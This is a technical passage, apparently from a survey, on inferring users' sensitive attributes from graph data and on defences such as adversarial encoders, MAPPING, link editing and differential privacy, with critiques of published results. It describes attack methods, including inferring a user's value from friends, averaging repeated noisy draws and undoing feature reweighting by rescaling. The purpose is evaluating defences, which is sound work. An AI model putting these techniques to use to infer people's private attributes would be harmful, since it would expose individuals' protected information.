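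Other work varies the strength of protection from person to person. *Privacy-preserving graph publishing with disentangled variational information bottleneck* (2024) adjusts how much it alters each node before publishing a graph, and *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026) matches the noise in each user's features to that user's privacy requirement.

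### Testing a finished encoder

The simulated attacker's failure is weak evidence of safety, because training optimized the encoder to beat that particular attacker. For example, an encoder could give everyone with attribute value 0 the number 0 and everyone with value 1 either −1 or +1 at random. Logistic regression, which relies on a steady trend, would fail, but a classifier that can use the size of the number and ignore its sign would be right every time.

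A meaningful test therefore starts once training is over:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute everyone's embeddings.
2. Train new attackers from scratch on people whose attribute is known. Use several types, including ones larger than the simulated attacker, and tune each of them.
3. Measure their success on other people, and compare it with the same attackers' success on undefended embeddings and with imputation.
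4. Repeat all of this for several separately trained encoders.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker used to test it. On Credit, Hu and Song's neural network reached 68.3% accuracy on GAE-MI's embeddings, up from 66.6% with no defence. A support vector machine reached only 65.0% on the same defended embeddings. A tester who compared that figure with 66.6% might have concluded that the defence helped a little.

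Repeated training matters because one run may hide an attribute well while another with the same settings hardly hides it. When Lin and colleagues trained the total variation version of GAL five times on MovieLens, the gender attacker's AUC averaged 0.585 with a standard deviation of 0.10. GAL's original results are hard to judge by this standard. Liao and colleagues write that they trained the model and then probed it with attackers, but their appendix describes training the attackers before the model.

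The tester should also try to infer a user's attribute from the embeddings of the user's neighbours. Lin and colleagues did this on MovieLens, using embeddings up to 32 steps away in the graph. Against all three defences they compared, the most successful attacks used either the user's own embedding or one from a single step away, particularly when the protection was weak.

**Repeated draws.** Encoders like vGPF's add another risk because they draw each embedding at random. If a service makes a new draw for every query, an adversary can request U's embedding 100 times and average the results, which cuts the random variation to a tenth. The tester should try this attack, and the owner can prevent it by drawing each embedding once and storing it.

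Training a representation to hide gender does not make it hide other attributes, such as religion. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that no useful representation can hide everything except the task label. They compare an adversary who has the embedding and the label with one who has only the label, since anyone who uses the service must reveal the label anyway. If guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time and a classifier that uses the embedding is right 75% of the time, the classifier is 1.5 times as accurate. There must then be some attribute that the adversary with the embedding can infer at least about 1.5 times as accurately as the one with only the label.

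The proof applies to any training method, but it assumes a finite set of possible inputs and labels, and some uncertainty about the label of every input. If the input fully determines the label, the result no longer holds, because the embedding can be the label itself. The theorem also guarantees only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute may be an artificial combination of features that nobody cares about. But Stadler and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Shmatikov in which features from a model that classified gender also revealed race. A tester should therefore try every sensitive attribute that has labels.

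### An adversary who also holds the graph

None of these defences changes what the contractor already knows. The neighbour calculation still gives a probability of 0.84 that U has the value 1, even if U's row is pure noise. A better encoder would also not affect Song and Palanisamy's Taipan, which never queries a model. Hiding the attribute would not help much either in cases like those where Olatunji and colleagues found that a model's output added nothing to estimating missing values.

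An embedding that hides the attribute on its own can still reveal it when combined with information about the user's friends. Suppose one coordinate of U's embedding records whether U and a friend, W, have the same value, and 70% of friends match regardless of U's value. If the groups are equal in size, an attacker learns nothing about U's value from the coordinate alone, and the attribute would count as perfectly hidden under both theorems on GAL. But a contractor who knows W's value can infer U's with certainty. The example is artificial, but a model that suggests friends has to learn how alike people are. The tester should therefore give the fresh attacker the friends' rows and known values along with U's row, and compare it with an attacker who has all of this except the embeddings.

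Defended embeddings can also reveal links, because many of these encoders are meant to predict them. PVGAE's defended embeddings still predicted friendships at Yale with an AUC of 0.841. An attacker could use them to guess which disclosing users are U's friends, then apply the neighbour calculation to those users. Where friends are alike, it is hard to remove what U's friends reveal about U from an embedding that predicts those friendships well.

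## Altering the graph and features before training or release

A platform that publishes its friendship graph, or passes it to another firm for training, has to change the data first. A better encoder doesn't help, because the recipient gets the data directly. The obvious step is to delete the sensitive attribute. The platform can also alter the features that correlate with the attribute, or the links that let someone infer it from a user's friends.

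### What remains after the column is deleted

Deleting the whole column, friends' values included, turns the neighbour-value case into the correlation-only case. The other features may still carry nearly everything the column did. Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, demonstrated this on an artificial network of 2,500 people with two yes/no sensitive attributes and six other features. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 0 only when two quantities are independent:

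$$\mathcal{V}^2(X,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^2(X,S) = \frac{\mathcal{V}^2(X,S)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{V}^2(X,X)\,\mathcal{V}^2(S,S)}}$$

Here $A_{kl}$ is the distance between persons $k$ and $l$ in their features, and $B_{kl}$ is the distance between them in their sensitive values, with both tables of distances shifted so that every row and column averages zero. $\mathcal{V}^2$ is the distance covariance and $\mathcal{R}^2$ the distance correlation. Unlike ordinary correlation, distance correlation detects the dependence in the earlier example of a number drawn from −1, 0 and 1 and its square, where $\mathcal{R}^2$ is 0.32. It also handles several attributes at once, since the distance between two people can be computed over any number of columns.

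Deleting the two sensitive columns lowered the distance correlation only from 0.728 to 0.727. The example is extreme because one of the remaining features separates the two groups by 20 standard deviations, which is enough on its own to identify everyone's group. In a second version, whose other features had little relation to the sensitive attributes, deletion lowered the correlation from 0.295 to 0.045. Deletion works when the remaining data doesn't reveal the sensitive attributes, which is rarely the case with data about people.

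### Editing the features

MAPPING is a method for editing a graph before anyone trains on it. Its first half deals with features:

1. Delete the sensitive columns, and compute each remaining feature's distance correlation with the sensitive attributes and with the task label.
2. Delete any feature whose correlation with the sensitive attributes exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.7.
3. Delete any feature that is both among the 20% most related to the sensitive attributes and among the 20% least related to the label.
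4. Give each surviving feature a weight, starting at 1, and train the weights.

Step 3 limits the damage to the task. A record of favourite music that tracks gender but not cancellations would go, while a count of logins that tracks both would stay unless it exceeded the cut-off. The training in step 4 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_r + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_w + \lambda_2 \mathcal{V}^2(\hat{X}, S) - \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_a$$

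where $\hat{X}$ is the table of reweighted features. The four terms are the change from the original features, the total size of the weights, the distance covariance with the sensitive attributes, and the error of a simulated attacker like the one in GAL. For several attributes, $S$ gets more columns and the attacker's error becomes an average over attributes.

A weight of zero deletes a feature, but any other weight only rescales it. If the platform multiplies a column by 0.1, the recipient can multiply it by 10, or put every column on a common scale, as many people do before training. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because halving every feature halves the distance covariance without hiding anything. Song and Palanisamy call distance covariance scale-invariant, but only distance correlation is. The deletions are therefore the dependable part of the procedure, and the reweighting may protect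 only against an attacker who doesn't rescale the features.

The method also needs everyone's sensitive values. It compares every pair of people in each round of training, so for 30,000 people it uses tables with 900 million entries.

### Removing, adding and reweighting links

Suppose the platform removes U's friendship with one of the three friends who have the value 1. The count goes from three against one to two against one, the odds fall from 5.4 to $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$, and the probability that U has the value 1 falls from 0.84 to 0.70. Removing a second such friendship lowers it to 0.50. Adding a fake friend with the value 0 has the same effect as removing one with the value 1. Removing the friend who has the value 0 backfires, raising the probability from 0.84 to 0.93.

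Removing friendships at random gives little protection. When each user had four friends, guessing the majority value among those friends was right 78% of the time. Randomly cutting everyone to three friends leaves accuracy at 78%, and cutting everyone to two lowers it only to 70%.

Targeted removal, which deletes only friendships between people with the same sensitive value, works better but loses many friendships. Suppose the two values are equally common and 70% of friendships join people with the same value. The platform would have to delete four out of every seven of these, or 40% of all friendships, before a friend's value gave no information about a user's own. Deleting more would make friends more likely to have different values than the same one, which an attacker could also use.

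Reweighting keeps the links but changes how much each one counts in message passing. If U's three friends with the value 1 each count a third as much as the fourth, who has the value 0, their weighted average is 0.5. Reweighting helps if the platform releases embeddings or predictions, but not if it releases the graph, because the recipient can ignore the weights.

None of these edits protects against an adversary who has another copy of the links, such as the contractor who can see U's friend list on the platform.

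MAPPING's second half chooses which links to remove by training a one-layer GCN on the edited features, with an adjustable weight on each link. The training rewards accurate predictions of the task label and penalises distance covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attributes. MAPPING then drops links whose final weight is below a threshold and restores the rest to full weight. The training objective depends on the task's predictions rather than on how much friends resemble each other, so it does not favour removing a friendship that reveals U's religion but has no bearing on whether U cancels.

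Yuan and colleagues, whose attack combined friendships with network position, designed a defence that targets the resemblance directly. A GNN and a small second network give each existing link a probability of being kept, and the publisher draws the released graph from those probabilities. Training solves

$$\min_{\text{sampler}}\ \max_{\text{attacker}}\ -\gamma L_{\text{adv}} + \eta L_{\text{dis}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

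$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of the paper's own attack on the edited graph, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages dropping links. $L_{\text{dis}}$ measures how far each person's proximity and role ratios are from the share of the population with that person's value. If U has the value 1, as does half of the population, $L_{\text{dis}}$ pushes U's proximity ratio from 0.75 towards 0.5. Computing $L_{\text{dis}}$ requires U's true value, so a platform that never had it would have to estimate it.

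The adversary sees the edited graph and all the other features, and knows the attribute for 10% of people. The table shows how often four older attacks inferred age correctly on Pokec-n. NetFense is an earlier link-editing defence.

| Attack | Original graph | Random removal | NetFense | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriInfer (a probabilistic network model) | 64.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
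| Community detection | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.7% | 31.9% |
| Classifier on Node2Vec embeddings | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Classifier on DeepWalk embeddings | 62.3% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 60.9% |

Learned removal lowered the attacker's score the most in every comparison, but never by more than 2.8 points, and its lead over NetFense was always below one point. Its main advantage is that it disturbs the graph less. When the methods were tuned to give similar privacy, the distance between the original and published distributions of friend counts was 0.19 for learned removal, 1.35 for random removal and 2.09 for NetFense. Yuan and colleagues also report that learned removal offered the best balance between task performance and protection against their own, stronger attack.

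*Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a more recent editing defence, which protects models that generate graphs. It ranks every link and every missing link by importance, flips the least important ones, and repeats until the number of flips reaches a chosen fraction of the number of links. It can edit either the training graphs or the generated ones. The ranking doesn't use any sensitive attribute, so the flips may or may not affect the friendships that reveal U.

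*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) goes further and trains the GNN on an invented graph that contains none of the private links but supports similar accuracy. This addresses an adversary who wants to reconstruct the network, but one who wants attributes might still do well. If the invented links work because they join similar people, U's invented neighbours will tend to share U's value, and the neighbour calculation will still succeed.

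### MAPPING on bank clients and defendants

The adversary in the MAPPING experiments downloads the edited features, edited links and task labels, and knows the sensitive attributes of up to 20% of people. The adversary then trains a GNN to infer everyone else's, without querying anyone's model. Song and Palanisamy's example is data that a company releases for a public competition.

In the experiments, the sensitive attribute was gender in the German dataset, age (above or below 25) in Credit, and race in Recidivism, which is called Bail in the ProIA tests. Recidivism links defendants with similar criminal histories and demographics, so like the other two datasets, it provides little evidence about friendships.

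The next table shows how the editing affected a GCN's predictions. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset | Task AUC, original data | Task AUC, edited data | Gap, original data | Gap, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.743 | 0.709 | 31.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Recidivism | 0.911 | 0.933 | 9.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Credit | 0.733 | 0.733 | 9.0 points | 1.4 points |

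Task performance dropped only slightly here, though the accuracy of a different GNN (GIN) fell from 87.6% to 82.7% on Recidivism. The German result makes the method look somewhat better than it is. About 70% of these clients have good credit, so a model that approved everyone would be right about as often as the edited GCN (70.8%) and would have no gap.

Most of the effect came from editing the features. On the German dataset, the gap was 25.7 points after editing only the links and 5.9 points after editing only the features.

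Song and Palanisamy tested leakage on only one of the real datasets, German. Editing the features made gender harder to infer, but editing the links had little effect, partly because MAPPING removed few of them. When they hid gender and age together, the attack on age worked about as well on the edited data as on the original, and it improved quickly as the adversary learned more clients' ages. Yet the gap between age groups in the GCN's predictions had fallen from 28.6 points to 4.9.

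### Taipan's test of MAPPING

Song and Palanisamy later tested Taipan, their query-free attack, on graphs edited with MAPPING. As before, the adversary learned from one half of each dataset and attacked the other. The table gives the average AUC across attributes.

| Dataset | Guessing by frequency | Original, GCN | Original, GraphSAGE | Original, GIN | Edited, GNN not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
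| German | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Credit | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Pokec-n | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pokec-z | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The paper doesn't say which type of GNN the attack used on the edited graphs, and the size of the effect depends on that choice. If it was a GCN, the editing lowered the attack's score by about 5 points on German, 6 on Credit, 3 on Pokec-n and less than 1 on Pokec-z. If it was a GIN, the attack scored nearly 3 points higher on the edited Pokec-z than on the original. Only the drop on Credit is convincing with either GNN, since the German test is so small. On Pokec-z, one of the two real social networks, the editing gave no meaningful protection.

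There is also some doubt about which defence the attack faced, because it is MAPPING in the text but "FairGNN" beside these rows in the results table. The table label is probably a mistake, since the settings listed in the text belong to MAPPING, and FairGNN trains a fair classifier without producing an edited graph for Taipan to attack.

The Taipan paper says that it followed MAPPING's defaults, but it gives the weight on the features' distance covariance, $\lambda_2$, as $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The MAPPING paper used $3.5 \times 10^{4}$ for German, a billion times more, and found the best results between $10^3$ and $10^5$. The weight on the corresponding penalty for links seems to differ by a factor of about 100 million. Minus signs dropped from or added to the exponents could explain both differences, as could a change in how the code scales its losses. But if the printed numbers are right,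 the Taipan paper tested its attack on a version of MAPPING with the main penalties practically switched off, and the results provide little evidence of how the method performs at full strength.

The test casts doubt on distance correlation as a guide to leakage. On Pokec-z, the distance correlation between embeddings and sensitive attributes was 0.33 for the original data and 0.15 for the edited data, yet the attack worked almost as well after editing. On Credit, the figures were 0.064 and 0.059, and the attack did little better than guessing. The comparison is not exact, because the original figures come from the adversary's half of each dataset, but an owner who relied on distance correlation alone would have misjudged the leakage for both networks.

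### When equal treatment protects the attribute

MAPPING was designed mainly for fairness, and its results raise the question of how much privacy fairness brings. The two coincide exactly in one situation. Demographic parity requires a model to give the same share of each group a positive prediction. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, prove that when an adversary sees only the predicted label, the best possible balanced accuracy for a yes/no attribute is

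$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)\big|\Big)$$

If the model predicts "cancels" for 70% of people with the value 1 and 30% of those with the value 0, the adversary's best rule is to answer 1 whenever the model predicts "cancels". This rule is right for 70% of each group, which matches the formula. If the two rates are equal, the adversary can only guess. In tests on tables of census and medical records, training for demographic parity brought the attack's accuracy close to 50%, but it also reduced the models' accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data.

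Equalized odds, another common fairness rule, does not stop the attack, as Aalmoes and colleagues confirm in their experiments. It requires equal error rates in both groups, given the true label, so a model that is right about everyone satisfies it. But if 70% of one group and 30% of the other cancel, that model's predicted cancellation rates differ by 40 points between the groups, and the attack is right 70% of the time.

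Equal rates of predicted labels are also not enough when the customer sees probabilities, because the whole distribution of probabilities has to be the same in both groups. Suppose the model gives everyone in one group either 0.9 or 0.1, and everyone in the other either 0.6 or 0.4, in the same proportions. The probabilities then identify each person's group exactly, even though the labels reveal nothing about it. On the census data, without any fairness training, the attack inferred sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.58 from labels and 0.68 from probabilities.

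A customer who knows the true label can learn more from a fair model than the formula suggests. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group cancel, and that the model is the most accurate one that predicts "cancels" for half of each group. Its only errors in the first group are people who cancelled when it predicted they would stay, and its only errors in the second are people who stayed when it predicted they would cancel. These errors affect 20% of people and reveal their group with certainty, even though the customer's average accuracy in guessing the group is still 70%, the same as from the true label alone. Real models make other errors too, so their errors would reveal the group less clearly.

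Demographic parity does not limit what embeddings reveal, because an embedding can encode gender in a coordinate that the final classifier ignores. The same is true of the graph and features. In Song and Palanisamy's tests, an undefended GraphSAGE model trained on Credit had demographic parity gaps of only 1.5 and 1.1 points for its two attributes. By the formula, an attacker who sees only the model's predicted labels can therefore reach a balanced accuracy of at most 51%. Taipan still reached an average AUC of 0.62 from the graph and features alone.

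Fairness training can also create a new leak. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 classifiers on photographs of faces, for tasks such as detecting a smile. Existing attacks inferred attributes such as gender less successfully from the fair models than from the biased ones. But fairness training had changed the predictions differently for different groups, so an adversary could beat the existing attacks by comparing the two models' predictions for the same person. If a platform replaces a biased model with a fairer one, any customer who saved the old model's predictions for U could make this comparison.

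## Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that the released output depends very little on any one protected unit, such as a link or a person. Its guarantee holds for every attacker, whatever they know and however they analyse the output, whereas testing a defence shows only how well it works against the attackers tested. But much of the information that reveals U's sensitive attributes is in other people's data, which the guarantee for U does not cover.

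### Links, nodes and features

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a randomised procedure that takes a graph and produces an output, such as a trained model. It satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ in one protected unit, and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(G) \in O] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(G') \in O] + \delta$$

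A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. *PrivDPR* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions for graphs, one protecting a single link and the other protecting a node with all its links. In a third version, local differential privacy, each user's device randomises the user's data before sending them, and the formula compares any two records that the user might hold.

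| Version | Protected unit | What it hides about U | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | One link | Whether U and W are friends | U's attribute |
| Node-level | One user, with all their links | Whether U is in the data, and with which friends | What other people's data reveal about U |
| Local, applied to features | One user's features | The attribute value on U's device | Every link |

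Privacy budgets add up across edges. If an edge-level guarantee has a budget of 1, U's whole list of four friends has a budget of 4, and a list of 400 friends has a budget of 400, which gives no meaningful protection. Budgets also add up when a platform makes several releases from the same data.

Two node-level guarantees with the same $\varepsilon$ can also differ in strength, because some methods compare graphs with and without a user, while others compare graphs before and after one user's data are replaced. Changing U's value from 0 to 1 is equivalent to removing U and then adding U back with the new value, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for adding or removing a user becomes $\varepsilon = 2$ for changing one.

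### Why a node is costly to hide

Suppose a platform wants to publish how many friends with the value 1 each user has. Flipping U's value changes the count of every friend of U by 1. If the platform also has to hide U's links, it must allow for the change in U's own count, which could drop from 400 to 0 if U had 400 friends and was removed from the graph.

The sensitivity $S$ is the largest distance that the output can move when one protected unit changes. The Gaussian mechanism, a standard way to achieve differential privacy, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

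$$S \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is 9.7 times $S$. If users can have up to 400 friends, removing one user changes the list of counts by up to $\sqrt{400^2 + 400} \approx 400$, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,900 on counts that cannot exceed 400. With a limit of four friends, the standard deviation is still 43 on counts that cannot exceed 4. By contrast, the total number of users with the value 1 changes by at most 1 when U leaves, and noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 hardly matters in a total of a million. Differential privacy suits statistics about large groups much better than outputs about individuals.

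Training a GNN has a similar problem. Private training usually limits how much each record can change the weights in one step, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Removing U from an ordinary table affects only U's contribution, but in a graph, message passing also carries U's data into other people's contributions. Suppose everyone has four friends, and U's friends aren't friends with each other and share no friends besides U. A two-layer GNN then uses U's features in its outputs for 17 people (U, U's four friends and 12 friends of friends). With 96 friends each, the number is 9,217.

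Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, one user affects every record in a training batch, so the noise has to grow with the size of the batch. Many methods therefore cap the number of links per user. This reduces the noise but discards real friendships, mostly those of the users with the most links.

### What the guarantee limits

Suppose the contractor knows everyone's data except U's value and estimates from U's friends that this value is 1 with probability 0.84. The platform then releases an output with a node-level guarantee that covers replacing U's data. Ignoring $\delta$, the release can multiply or divide the contractor's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

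| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Possible range after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 22,000 | Almost 0 to almost 1 |

A strong guarantee therefore keeps the contractor's figure close to 0.84 but doesn't bring it back to 0.5. Even if the platform removed U from training, the friends' values would stay the same, and so would the 0.84.

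The limit is looser for a contractor who doesn't know the friends' values, because the release may reveal something about each of them, and through them about U. If five people's values are closely related, the combined limit can be as high as $e^{5\varepsilon}$.

Yeom and colleagues defined an attack's advantage as its success rate on people in the training data minus its success rate on others, and proved that differential privacy bounds this gap. The definition shows why. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the chance that an attack infers U's value correctly when U is in the training data, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the chance when U is not. With $\delta = 0$,

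$$p_{\text{in}} \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - p_{\text{in}} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - p_{\text{out}})$$

The gap therefore cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, and it is often much smaller. If the attack is right 84% of the time without U's data, then with U's data it can be right at most 85.5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at most 94% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

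The bound does not limit $p_{\text{out}}$. If a model learns from a million other people that a certain pattern of friendships and tastes goes with the value 1, it will learn nearly the same pattern with or without U's data. The noise that hides one person's contribution is too small to hide what a million people have in common, and noise large enough to hide that would make the model useless.

### Private training against the white-box attack

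Jayaraman and Evans tested this on their census and hospital data. They retrained their models with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, then repeated the white-box attack, which uses the neurons most correlated with a sensitive value. The table gives the precision of the attack without imputation for the top 100 people.

| Records the adversary knows | Hispanic, Texas-100X: ordinary training | Hispanic, Texas-100X: private training | Asian, Census19: ordinary training | Asian, Census19: private training |
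|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

On the hospital data, the differences are within the margin of error. On the census data, private training seems to have helped the attacker, if anything. Precision rose in seven of the nine combinations of sample size and source that the researchers tried, and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest that the noise strengthened the link between some neurons and race. The average correlation with race for the ten best neurons rose from 0.29 to 0.38. That increase is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the nine results are not independent, so the evidence that private training helps the attacker is weak.

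The evidence that differential privacy failed to help is much stronger. On the private hospital model, the attack's precision was 0.49 for patients in the training data and 0.48 for other patients, an advantage of 0.01 by a measure like that of Yeom and colleagues. The guarantee held, but the model still helped the adversary a great deal: with 50 known records, the attack beat imputation by 0.22.

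The experiment used tabular data, so it doesn't show how a differentially private GNN would perform. There is little reason to expect a better result, since a GNN also learns from the pattern of friendships.

### Noise added on users' devices

Local differential privacy is meant for users who do not trust the platform with their data. Sajadmanesh (2020), in *Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, written with Gatica-Perez, describes a method for a server that already knows the friendships, such as a messaging service, and wants to train a GNN on private information, such as the apps on each user's phone. Each device does the following:

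1. Choose $m$ of the user's $d$ features at random.
2. Turn each chosen feature into −1 or +1. The higher the value, the likelier a +1.
3. Send 0 for every other feature.

The server rescales the reports so that they are correct on average. The best choice of $m$ is $\varepsilon/2.18$, rounded down, but at least 1 and at most $d$. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, each device therefore reports on a single feature, even if it holds thousands.

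Suppose the yes/no attribute is the only feature. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a device gives the true answer with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. After rescaling, a report is either 1.58 or −0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.96, so one report is weak evidence of the true answer. But a GNN starts by averaging over each user's friends, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.48 for four friends and 0.048 for 400. More generally, Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of friends.

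Most users have too few friends for this averaging to work well, so the method adds a step called KProp, which repeats it to include friends of friends and more distant users. On the two networks with the most links per node, accuracy began to fall after four rounds, probably because of over-smoothing.

The neighbour calculation infers U's value from the average over U's friends, so a method that recovers this average for the GNN also recovers it for an adversary. Suppose again that each friend shares U's value with probability 0.7. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a friend's report agrees with U's true value with probability $0.7 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.27 \approx 0.59$. The table shows how often the majority among friends matches U's value, assuming friends are independent and counting ties as coin flips.

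| Number of friends | Using their true values | Using their noisy reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 64% |
| 16 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

With 100 friends, the server can infer U's value almost every time, even though every friend has a valid privacy guarantee and U may have sent nothing. The server would be right less often with real friends, because they are not independent, and less often still if the attribute were one of many features, because few of U's friends would happen to report on it.

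One of Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez's accuracy tests closely resembles an attribute inference attack, though they did not run one. The task was to predict which of ten countries each of 7,083 LastFM users came from, and Duddu and colleagues had treated location on LastFM as a sensitive attribute. Users in the training data reported their country using randomised response, which replaces the true answer with a random wrong one at a set rate. With a privacy budget of 1 and ten countries, the true answer is kept with probability $e/(e+9)$, or 23%.

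A GNN trained directly on these reports predicted the country correctly for 28% of the test users, who had not reported theirs, even with noise. Averaging the reports over the network before training raised accuracy to 82%. The features had a separate privacy budget of 1, and accuracy was still 77% when that budget was cut to 0.01. A GNN that used only the links, the noisy countries and each user's number of friends reached 66%.

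By the paper's standard, 82% is a success because the model stays useful without anyone reliably disclosing their country, but the same figure also measures how much the model leaks about a test user who wanted to keep their country secret.

To keep the server from averaging repeated draws, each device stores its first noisy report and sends the same one every time.

### GERAI: noise in a recommender

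*Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents GERAI, a GNN recommender that uses differential privacy specifically against attribute inference. GERAI adds noise to the user's features, which include gender, age and occupation, with a local privacy budget of 20. It also adds noise to the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, with a budget of 0.4.

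The researchers tested the method on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. Their attacker knows which films each person rated and which films the system recommends to them. The attacker trains a neural network on 80% of users and uses it to infer the attributes of the rest. The table gives the attacker's F1 scores with five recommendations per user. The last row shows how often a film the user had rated, but the researchers had held back from training, appeared among the five.

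| | No noise | Noise in the loss only | Noise in the features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.851 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| Age, three groups | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Occupation, 21 groups | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.260 |
| Held-back film recommended | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.333 |

The drop for gender is substantial, and recommendations got only slightly worse. The drops for age and occupation are about two points each on a test set of about 189 people, so they could be due to chance.

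The paper does not specify how it averaged F1. But in a further test with four other types of attacker, nearly all the gender scores are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests that they are ordinary accuracies. If the scores above are also accuracies, the baseline for gender is about 0.71, the share of men in the dataset, and the noise removed roughly two-thirds of the attacker's gain over guessing that everyone is a man. The four other attackers scored between 0.43 and 0.66 on GERAI, all worse than that guess.

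A more basic problem is that the attack combines the recommended and rated films in a single list, so the classifier cannot tell which are which. Poorer recommendations then contaminate the list of films the person really rated. A sensible attacker would keep the two apart, or ignore the recommendations if they didn't help. GERAI does not protect ratings the attacker already has, so the relevant baseline is the attacker's success with ratings alone, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

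The formal guarantees are also weaker than they appear. A budget of 20 allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of almost 500 million. In practice, the method sends only eight randomly chosen features per user, with a budget of 2.5 each. If gender is among them and the noisy report clearly favors one gender, the odds change by a factor of about 12.

The budget of 0.4 protects one training example, which records that a user rated one film and not another. Someone who rated 100 films contributes at least 100 such examples, so their whole history has a budget of at least 40. The amount of noise may also be wrong. The printed algorithm adds noise to a sum over about 80,000 examples, but the amount it adds is correct only for their average. If the code matches the printed version, the noise is about 80,000 times too small. This may be a misprint, but either way GERAI's results are better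 read as a test of noise in general than as evidence for the stated budgets.

### Noise added to released embeddings

A platform could instead train normally and add noise to the embeddings before sending them to the contractor. It then has to account for how each user's value affects every embedding in the file. Suppose each user's embedding is the average of their friends' values, and everyone has four friends. Flipping U's value changes each friend's embedding by 0.25 but leaves U's own unchanged.

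If the platform adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every number, a contractor who knows all the other values can correctly infer U's value from one friend's row 73% of the time. Combining all four friends' rows halves the noise and raises this to 89%. Noise that seems sufficient for one row can therefore be far too small when the contractor combines several.

To get a guarantee for U's value, the platform has to use the sensitivity of the whole file, which is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the numbers in the file lie between 0 and 1, so a single row would retain hardly any useful information. The platform could instead add the noise during message passing, as a method called GAP does, so that the model can adapt to it in training.

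The GERAI experiments included DPNE, a method for making network embeddings differentially private. The attacker saw recommendations based on these embeddings, not the embeddings themselves. Averaged over six recommendation list lengths, the attacker's score for inferring gender was 0.784 with DPNE and 0.792 with BPR, an ordinary recommender without privacy protection. The two systems differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that the noise did much to hide gender.

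### Taipan on private synthetic graphs

A platform can also publish an artificial graph that resembles the real one. PrivDPR trains a neural network to reproduce each node's PageRank, a score for how central it is, and adds noise during training. It then uses the trained network to generate new links. PrivDPR has a node-level guarantee, but it generates only links, so the guarantee doesn't cover any real user features the platform publishes with them.

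Song and Palanisamy ran Taipan, their query-free attack, on graphs from PrivDPR with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and three values of $\varepsilon$. The table gives the average AUC across attributes. The range for undefended graphs covers three types of GNN.

| Dataset | Guessing by frequency | No defence | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.54 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
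| Credit | 0.50 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pokec-n | 0.48 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
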